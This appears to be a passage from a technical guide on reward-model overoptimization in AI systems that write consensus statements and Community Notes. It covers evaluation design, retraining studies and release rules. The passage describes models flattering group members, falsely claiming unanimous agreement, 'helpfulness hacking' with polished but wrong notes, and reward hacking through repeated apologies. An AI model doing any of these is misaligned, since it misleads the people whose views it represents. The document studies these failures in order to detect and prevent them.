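- Putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A statement generator's prompt contains every member's opinion, which is similar information. The reference model may therefore flatter people before any optimization, and an auditor should check it too.
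- The team trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the instructions played those values down. An operator who uses a prompted model as the predictor should be careful about telling it to reward unifying or supportive statements.

### Flattering people who disagree

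An assistant has one user to please, but a consensus statement has several readers, and praise for one side may annoy another. Suppose three members want lower speed limits and two don't. The table gives made-up ratings for three versions of the same compromise.

| Version | Three who want lower limits | Two who don't | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Praises the first side's concern for children | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
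| Praises everyone's concern for the community | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Between the first two versions, the plain one wins under the lowest-score rule, but the one-sided praise wins under both the average and a majority election, so disagreement within the group is only a partial defense against flattery. The third version wins under every rule, although it adds nothing to the compromise. Optimizing for a divided group should therefore favor flattery that offends nobody, such as praise for the whole group or a mention of each person's favorite reason.

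Exaggerated agreement is especially hard for the predictor to detect. A predictor like DeepMind's is given only one member's opinion at a time, so it can't check whether "we all agree" is true. A real member who hasn't read the other opinions can't check either, and may rate the statement more highly out of respect for a consensus that doesn't exist.

### Helpfulness hacking in Community Notes

Community Notes has a defense against one-sided appeal built into its scoring formula. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the system fits the formula

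$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $r_{un}$ is the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note publicly if this score is high enough.

For example, let $\mu$ be 0.4, let every user be equally generous ($i_u=0$), and let $f_u$ be −1 for users on the left and 1 for users on the right. A note with average ratings of 0.2 from the left and 1.0 from the right has $i_n=0.2$ and $f_n=0.4$. A note with an average of 0.7 from both sides has $i_n=0.3$ and $f_n=0$, so it scores higher. If 100 people on the right and 20 on the left rated both notes, a plain average would favor the first by 0.87 to 0.70. (The real system also pulls scores toward zero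 when a note has few ratings.)

The formula discounts appeal to one side but has no term for accuracy, so Li and colleagues worry about "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished notes that are wrong. Requiring support from both sides doesn't help if a misleading note persuades both. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling plausible evidence for almost any claim. Unlike the bland notes they also predict, misleading notes can be detailed and interesting.

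Ratings seem to track accuracy imperfectly. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied 634 human-written health notes that raters had found helpful. GPT-4.1 checked whether each note's sources were relevant and, if so, whether the note represented them correctly. About 11% failed the first check and another 14% failed the second. Among notes that raters had found unhelpful, 56% failed one or the other. In this sample, which had equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful notes, these rates imply a correlation of about 0.32 between being rated helpful and passing both checks.

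Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that had failed the second check and found unsupported claims, misread sources and overgeneralizations. Those errors don't show that fluency persuaded the raters, who may not have opened the links. A note can also be true even if its source doesn't support it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Ratings may therefore work well for ordinary notes, but the study doesn't show how they would work for notes optimized to get high ratings.

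### AI-written notes since 2025

X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025 but left the ratings to people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that in the first seven months, X publicly displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. The AI and human writers wrote about different posts, so the difference may not reflect the quality of the writing.

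Li and Bakker (2026) made a closer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, using 108,169 ratings of notes written by people and by their own AI writer. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters each rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only 0.01 higher. Raters' comments suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. An average across all raters would have hidden the difference between groups, so operators of consensus systems should report ratings separately for members who started on different sides.

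X's own AI writer goes further and optimizes for ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two language models, one of which is a version of Grok trained further on what people had previously found helpful. Each of the two writes up to three drafts, and a small model trained on past ratings picks the best. Other models then reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One of them compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources to check that the sources support the note.

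In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, so its notes succeeded about 1.6 times as often as all other notes. The system is the closest deployed equivalent to a consensus generator trained on endorsement, and its results show that such a generator can do well with real raters. But these results depend on ratings, so they can't show whether the notes are more accurate or just more appealing. The team works for the company that runs Community Notes, and it didn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the filters. An independent fact-check of notes from both language models would directly test for helpfulness hacking.

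### Comparing the statement with what people wrote

An auditor can test a statement's claims of agreement without asking anyone to rate it. The auditor splits the statement into separate claims and records whether each member's opinion supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The results for the 2022 system's statement on speed limits would look roughly like this.

| Claim | Wanted some 30 mph limits reduced | Wanted lower limits generally | Mostly content |
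|---|---|---|---|
| Current limits are appropriate | Partly supports | Contradicts | Supports |
| Enforcement should be stricter near pedestrians | Supports | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Drivers should learn how speed affects fuel use and pollution | Not mentioned | Gives the reason but not the proposal | Not mentioned |

None of the claims has support in all three opinions. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a good compromise may contain a proposal that nobody had thought of, but it would be more honest to introduce these points with "we propose" than with "we all agree", which is false. The auditor should also list what each member most wanted and check whether the statement includes it, which would catch the missing request for lower limits.

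To see whether optimization has made false claims of agreement more common, the auditor can run the optimized generator and the reference model on the same groups and count how often each one's claims of agreement contradict at least one opinion. A language model can check the claims first. A person should then review every contradiction it finds and a sample of the claims it marks as supported, because a smooth paraphrase can mislead a model too.

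### Checking facts

Factual claims need a separate check, even if a member supplied them. *GitSearch* (2026) gives evaluators of Community Notes useful questions about whether the information is correct, whether the sources exist, are credible and directly support the note, and whether the note leaves out necessary context. The evaluators rate helpfulness separately.

Wu and colleagues recommend doing the checks in order, so that a note gets credit for helpfulness only after it passes the tests of relevance and correctness. For consensus statements, an operator could likewise check the facts in the top few drafts before choosing one. If a draft contains an error, the group should see the correction, because silently editing a statement people have already endorsed would misrepresent what they agreed to.

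### Asking members about their own views

Members know better than any auditor whether a statement describes their views correctly. The operator can show each person their original opinion beside the statement and ask two questions before asking how much they agree:

1. Does the statement attribute any view to you that you don't hold?
2. Does it leave out the point that matters most to you?

The answers are still self-reports, and someone who enjoys the statement may overlook a mistake. But these questions are narrower than asking for agreement, which people may confuse with writing quality, and people can check the statement against the original opinion.

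The operator should report results for whole statements as well as for individuals. If 10% of members say that a statement misrepresents them, and these errors are independent across members, about 41% of statements for groups of five misrepresent at least one member.

### Rating again after a delay or a critique

Flattery might raise ratings most on first reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and underestimated longer-term patterns in what users prefer. An operator could ask members to rate a statement immediately and again a week later. Ratings may drift for other reasons, so members would also need to rate statements from the reference model. If ratings of the optimized statements fall further than ratings of the reference model's statements, the optimized statements'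 early advantage was partly superficial.

Another option is to show people a critique before the second rating. Suppose the optimized generator's statements average 5.8 at first and 4.9 after a critique, while the reference model's go from 5.4 to 5.2. The optimized statements are rated higher than the reference model's before the critique but lower after it. The critiques should point to specific opinions or sources, because a persuasive critic can also turn people against a good statement. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI criticize a note and another defend it, with a human rater deciding between them.

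*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that criticism is useful. It examines notes that Grok drafts and then revises using raters' suggestions. Across 285 revisions, helpfulness improved most when suggestions challenged the draft's main claim. But helpfulness was again measured by ratings, and the raters chose which notes to criticize, so the result doesn't establish that the revised notes were more accurate.

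### Who should have the final say

One objection to all these checks is that a democratic process should be accountable to its participants. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who writes them, and that human raters should remain the only judges. This argument is even stronger for consensus statements, which are supposed to express the members' own views. A fact-checker who could veto a statement would have power over the group without having been elected.

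Approval means less when it rests on false information. A member might accept a compromise only because the statement falsely says that everyone else has. The operator can correct this and still leave the decision to the members by showing them the results of the checks and letting them vote again. The group can then decide what to recommend, while each member decides whether the statement describes their own view. Neither kind of approval shows whether a factual claim is true, such as the claim that a 20 mph limit reduces deaths.

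A final vote also doesn't let voters control which options reach them. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* complains that influence over the notes is passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told the publication that people clearly value the AI notes. Both may be right, because people can like the notes they see without having any say over which posts the bots write about. In a consensus system, members who rate only the winning draft can't endorse one that the predictor rejected, so the operator should let them see other drafts or propose changes.

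If the members still endorse a factual error after seeing the correction, the operator can publish the statement as the group's view, with the correction beside it.

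## Checking with new participants and retraining the predictor

Statements can pass every check on their wording and facts and still lose support as optimization gets stronger. Detecting this loss requires *fresh human evaluation*, meaning ratings of the optimized generator's statements by people whose data did not train the predictor. Bakker and colleagues report practical details from their own sessions that would help in running such a test. The evidence on retraining comes almost entirely from simulations with general-purpose assistants.

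### A test that can reveal overoptimization

The test builds on the earlier procedure for choosing the number of drafts, but it uses the same groups and questions to compare selecting among drafts with training the generator. Suppose there are seven versions of the system: the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts from the reference model, and copies of the generator saved early, midway and late in reinforcement learning. The single draft is the baseline.

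1. Decide how to measure endorsement and write the definition down.
2. Recruit new groups of five and collect their opinions on four questions, from topics that neither model trained on.
3. Have every version produce a statement for each group and question, and record its predicted endorsement.
4. Show each group the baseline statement and three of the other six, rotating which three.
5. Present the statements one at a time in random order, without saying where they came from. Then present them all again in a new random order, and average each person's two ratings.
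6. Convert the predictor's scores to expected ratings, as in the earlier test of the highest-scoring drafts, and plot each version's actual rating against its expected one.

The first step is to define endorsement before seeing the results, because an operator who chose a definition afterward could probably find one under which endorsement had risen. Shao measured how often the same 100 human groups reached full consensus on a logic puzzle, and the rate varied with the definition. It was 24% when each member's last tracked solution carried forward, 52% when only submitted answers counted, and 57% when members who never posted a message didn't count. For consensus statements, the possible measures include the average rating, the lowest rating and the share of groups in which everyone agrees at least somewhat. The operator also has to decide in advance how to treat people who leave partway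 through.

Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session because they wanted diverse opinions. New participants also matter when testing for overoptimization, because a predictor may be unusually accurate for people whose ratings it trained on. That would make the gap between predicted and actual endorsement look smaller than it will be in use.

Session length limits each question to four statements. Bakker and colleagues allowed five minutes for writing an opinion, up to two minutes for generating statements and about a minute for rating each one. If showing each statement takes another full minute, four questions with four statements each take an hour, the upper end of their 45-to-60-minute sessions.

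If versions share drafts, some will produce the same statement. For example, the best of 64 drafts will also be the best of a random 16 of them one time in four. When this happens, the group needs to rate the statement only once, and the comparison counts as a tie because searching more drafts made no difference.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the operator wants to know whether people prefer one version to another. If the true win rate is $p$, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% with

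$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

independent comparisons. A win rate of 60% needs 194 comparisons, 55% needs about 780, and 52% needs about 4,900.

Ratings from real groups aren't independent, because the same person answers four questions and all five members of a group react to the same statements. If a group supplies $m$ comparisons and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the operator needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many comparisons as with independent ratings. Exclusions also add to the cost. Bakker and colleagues' consistency filter kept only 69% of the people in their evaluations, so a group of five supplies about 14 usable comparisons over four questions. The table gives the size of a test that could detect a 55% win rate, with payments at the study's average of £14 per person.

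| Correlation within a group | Groups | People | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 285 | £4,000 |
| 0.05 | 93 | 465 | £6,500 |
| 0.1 | 129 | 645 | £9,000 |
| 0.2 | 202 | 1,010 | £14,100 |

Bakker and colleagues' results offer a rough check on these figures. With 224 participants, they found that their 70-billion-parameter system beat a 1.4-billion-parameter version 59.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.7% to 64.7%). An interval that wide corresponds to about 300 independent comparisons, so 780 would take about 570 people. (They compared group averages rather than individual ratings, so the match is only approximate.)

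The table covers a test in which every group rates both versions. In the seven-version test, each optimized version appears for only half of the questions. At a correlation of 0.1, comparing each optimized version with the baseline would take about 900 people and cost about £12,600.

The operator can analyze the ratings with the type of regression that Bakker and colleagues used. It treats the seven answer options as ordered without assuming equal steps between them, and it lets both the average rating and the difference between versions vary by participant and by question. Since five people rate each statement, the operator should also let both vary by group, which the team's formula did not do.

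### Reading a gap, a plateau and a decline

These made-up results show three patterns that could appear with the same predicted ratings.

| Version | Predicted rating | Actual, widening gap | Actual, plateau | Actual, decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Best of 4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best of 16 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Best of 64 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
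| Late in training | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

With a widening gap, people still like each version more than the one before, but by less than predicted. Ordinary selection on noisy scores produces this pattern, so the operator can keep optimizing if the gain is worth the extra drafts, but should lower the forecasts. In the plateau, going past 16 drafts doesn't make people like the statement more, so the operator should stop there. The decline is the worst form of overoptimization, because people like the version with the highest predicted rating less than any other, including the single draft.

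A flat line in a small test doesn't establish a plateau. If the margin of error is 0.2 points, the first two patterns look the same up to 64 drafts. The operator should also plot selection and reinforcement learning separately, because a statement found by selection may be very different from one produced by reinforcement learning, even if they have the same predicted rating.

The average rating can rise even as ratings fall among some of the people a consensus system is supposed to include. If ratings rise by 0.3 for the 80% of members in the majority and fall by 0.8 for the other 20%, the average still rises by 0.08. Plots of the lowest rating in each group, and of ratings from each side of the question, would show the decline.

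The optimized predictor's own scores are the same in all three patterns, so they can't be used to tell the patterns apart. The scores would also rise with more drafts even if the predictor scored the drafts at random.

### What a second predictor can replace

A second predictor, trained on ratings from a different group of people, can score thousands of statements between tests with human participants. Its value depends on how many of the first predictor's mistakes it avoids.

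In the earlier example, half of the variance in scores is error, and the best of 16 drafts has a predicted gain of 2.50 but an actual gain of 1.25. The table shows the gain that a second predictor of the same accuracy would estimate for that draft.

| Share of error variance common to both predictors | Gain reported by the second predictor | Exaggeration that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | All of it |
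| Half | 1.88 | Half |
| Nine-tenths | 2.38 | A tenth |

The shared part could be large for consensus statements, since a general taste for polished writing would affect both sets of ratings.

A second predictor can therefore rule versions out, but it can't justify a release. Statements on which the two predictors disagree are good ones to test with people. The second predictor also becomes less independent each time the operator uses it to choose between versions, so an operator who does this often should keep a third in reserve.

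### Retraining on the generator's latest statements

When a test reveals a decline, its ratings also provide the information the predictor lacked. In the three-statement example, the eloquent case for 20 mph everywhere makes up 2% of the reference model's drafts, so it appears about twice in 100 rated drafts. After reinforcement learning with a $\beta$ of 0.005, it makes up 69% of the generator's statements, so the predictor would quickly learn from new ratings that people don't endorse it.

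Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining in simulation. In each round, a generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 general instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. The team trained a new predictor on these choices and then optimized the generator against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, nearly always with eight random seeds. The generator had 410 million parameters and the predictors had 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by current standards.

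| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the predictor on | All rounds, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or the latest round | All rounds worked best |
| Which predictor to optimize | The latest one, or a combination of all the predictors so far | Little difference with small predictors; combining helped more with larger ones |
| Where to start the generator | The reference model, the previous round's generator, or a blend | The reference model was the most robust |

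Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, which is more than 100 times the divergence that selecting the best of 16 drafts can produce. Fourth-round generators that had restarted from the reference model still had positive scores in that range. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

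Part of the advantage of using all rounds must come from having more data, since the fourth predictor trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But predictors trained only on the latest round had the same amount of data as the first and still outperformed it. Comparisons of the optimized generator's answers therefore seem to improve the predictor more than the same number of comparisons of ordinary answers.

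Starting from the previous generator worked badly. It overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending its weights with earlier ones produced steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. These results seem to conflict with the success of reference resets, described earlier, in which the current generator regularly becomes the new reference model. Resets may work only when the generator hasn't yet overoptimized. An operator should therefore continue only from a copy that people have tested.

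Wolf and colleagues also found that the average predicted and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but at high divergence their overall distributions still grew apart. In a human test, the operator should compare the full distributions of predicted and actual ratings, not just their averages, especially among the highest scores.

Retraining can also entrench a predictor's mistakes, a failure that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call *alignment collapse*. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the predictor as fixed, although the generator's statements will become the predictor's next training data. A generator that allowed for this would maximize

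$$\tilde{r}(s) = r(s) + \bar{g}\cdot I(s)$$

Here $r(s)$ is the predictor's score for statement $s$. The vector $I(s)$ is the shift in the predictor's parameters that would result from training it a little more on $s$, and $\bar{g}$ is the direction of shift that would raise the generator's average score fastest. For a typical overrated statement, the second term is negative because people's low ratings will lower later scores. Standard training omits this term, so the generator keeps producing statements that the predictor overrates.

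In Gauthier and colleagues' small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the predictor was too simple to represent people's true preferences. For example, suppose people give 80-word statements an average rating of 5, 120-word statements 6, 160-word statements 5 and 200-word statements 2, but the predictor can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Ratings of statements between 80 and 120 words teach it that longer is better, so the generator starts writing 200-word statements. If the predictor then trains only on statements of 160 to 200 words, it learns the opposite, and the generator moves to the other extreme. To learn that ratings peak around 120 words, the predictor needs ratings from both rounds and enough capacity to represent a peak.

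The two studies may reach such different conclusions because Gauthier and colleagues' theory assumes that the predictor retrains only on the current generator's outputs, while Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping the old comparisons too. Gauthier and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty based on the missing term, and it improved the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the remedy assumes that the new ratings are right. If people rate flattery highly, the missing term will favor flattery as well.

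In 2022, Bakker and colleagues took the safer course of restarting both models from the original Chinchilla for their second round and training them on the ratings from both rounds. An operator who uses reinforcement learning can do the equivalent by pooling all the ratings, retraining the predictor from its base model and restarting the generator from the reference model.

### Updating the predictor without new ratings

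New ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to update the predictor without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the texts a predictor trains on and the texts it later scores. Its method gives more weight to old comparisons of texts that the current generator is likely to write. This can make better use of existing ratings, but if only two of 100 rated statements resemble the new ones, the correction depends almost entirely on the ratings of those two.

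*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) proposes R2M, a method that updates the predictor at every training step.

1. The generator writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The predictor scores them, using both the text and the generator's *hidden states*, the internal numbers that the generator computes while processing the text.
3. The generator trains on these scores.
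4. The predictor treats its highest-scoring response to each prompt as the better one and its lowest-scoring response as the worse one, and trains on that pair.

Retraining changes only the predictor's scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, which keeps the extra computing low. The predictor's training also includes a term that spreads out its scores, because the responses become so alike late in training that the predictor would otherwise score them almost equally.

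The table gives the percentage of comparisons each system's responses won. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the chat responses, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries.

| Training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.6 | 42.3 |
| Fixed predictor | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer updated from the predictor's own scores, no hidden states | 31.8 | 66.9 |
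| R2M | 38.2 | 81.6 |

These gains are large, and they seem to come from the hidden states, because training the predictor on its own choices without them (third row) barely helped with chat and made the summaries worse. Huang and colleagues also point out that R2M gives higher scores than a fixed predictor, which they take as a sign of good calibration. This is weak evidence, because a predictor that learns to spread out its scores can give higher ones without the responses getting better.

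In their example of overoptimization, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The generator learned to keep apologizing, and training collapsed. A consensus generator could learn a similar habit, such as adding "We are sorry that we could not satisfy everyone." If that sentence earned the highest score, R2M would label the statement containing it as the better one and train the predictor on its own mistake. The hidden states might help the predictor detect the pattern, but they contain no new information about what the group thinks of it, so such a method can't fix the problem by itself.

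### Letting participants choose and correct

Tessler and colleagues doubt that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly. The operator can allow for this by letting the group make the final choice. The Habermas Machine partly did this, since participants ranked four finalist statements.

Showing finalists could recover most of what the predictor's errors cost. In the example with equal parts real difference and error, the top-scoring draft of 16 has an actual gain of 1.25. If the group sees the four highest-scoring drafts and picks the one it likes best, the gain rises to about 1.7, close to the 1.77 that a perfect predictor would achieve. (This treats the group as one person with a settled preference, so a real group would gain less.)

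Having several finalists also helps with rare, overrated statements, as long as those statements don't fill every place. With 16 drafts in the speed-limit example, the good compromise almost always reaches a final of four. If people recognize it, acceptability rises from 0.76 to about 0.90. With 1,000 drafts, about 20 are versions of the 20 mph statement, and they take all four places. The operator should therefore remove near-copies before choosing the finalists, and could reserve one place for a random draft from the reference model.

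Tessler and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, showing participants the predictions about them during the deliberation so that they can correct any that are wrong. In the speed-limit discussion, the system might show the participant who wanted lower limits its prediction that they would "somewhat agree" that current limits are appropriate. The participant could change this to "disagree", and the system would rerun the selection with the corrected answer. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that the system could ask someone a clarifying question when its predictions for that person are very uncertain.

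Corrections are imperfect evidence because people may adjust their answers toward the prediction they see, and someone who wants a particular outcome can exaggerate. To measure the predictor's accuracy, an operator should collect some ratings before revealing any predictions. Corrections can still be useful for retraining if the operator remembers that people are more likely to correct errors that annoy them than errors that suit them.

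### Fatigue, cost and overfitting to the human test

When raters get tired, their ratings make it hard to tell versions apart. Li and colleagues worry that AI-written notes could overwhelm the people who rate Community Notes, and they suggest reusing notes that people have already approved for similar posts. That wouldn't work for consensus statements because each group needs its own, so the operator has to ask for fewer ratings instead. To detect fatigue, the operator can have people rate the same statement twice and compare the two ratings. If the two ratings differ more on the fourth question than on the first, the sessions are too long.

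A serious project could afford the retraining and testing. Bakker and colleagues paid roughly £11,000 a round for training data. Three rounds of retraining and one seven-version test would cost about £45,000, close to the £46,000 they spent on their whole study. These figures are in 2022 prices and exclude computing and staff.

An operator who repeatedly tests versions and keeps the one with the best human ratings is also optimizing against those ratings. If seven versions are equally good and each one's average rating has a standard error of 0.08 points, the highest-rated version can be expected to score 0.11 points above the average by luck. Recruiting new people for the next test doesn't help if the operator keeps adjusting the system to the same questions. The operator should compare versions on one set of questions and reserve another set for a final test of the chosen version, with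 new groups and without adjusting the system further.

If each release is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, small losses can also add up to serious damage over ten releases without any single test failing. The final test should therefore include a fixed comparison, such as the best of 16 drafts from the original reference model.

### When to release, stop or roll back

The operator should set the rule before the final test, including the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the new version's true win rate against the current one must be at least 45%. With the equivalent of 780 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

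| New version's win rate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 52.5% to 59.5% | Release it if it passes the other checks |
| 51% | 47.5% to 54.5% | Stop optimizing and keep the current version, unless the new one is cheaper or safer |
| 48% | 44.5% to 51.5% | Keep the current version, since the test can't rule out an unacceptable loss |
| 46% | 42.5% to 49.5% | Reject the new version, or roll it back if it is already in use |

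To be released, the version should also do no worse than the fixed comparison, by the same margin. The lowest rating in each group shouldn't fall, and neither should ratings from people on either side of the question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks to the human judgments. For consensus statements, the checks should also include the tests for vagueness, false claims of agreement and factual errors, and a clear failure on any of these three should block a release even at a 56% win rate.

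After a rollback, the operator can retrain on the pooled ratings. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest planning for about three rounds. If a round doesn't measurably increase actual endorsement, the operator should go back to the weakest optimization that did as well and spend the remaining money on showing groups more than one finalist.
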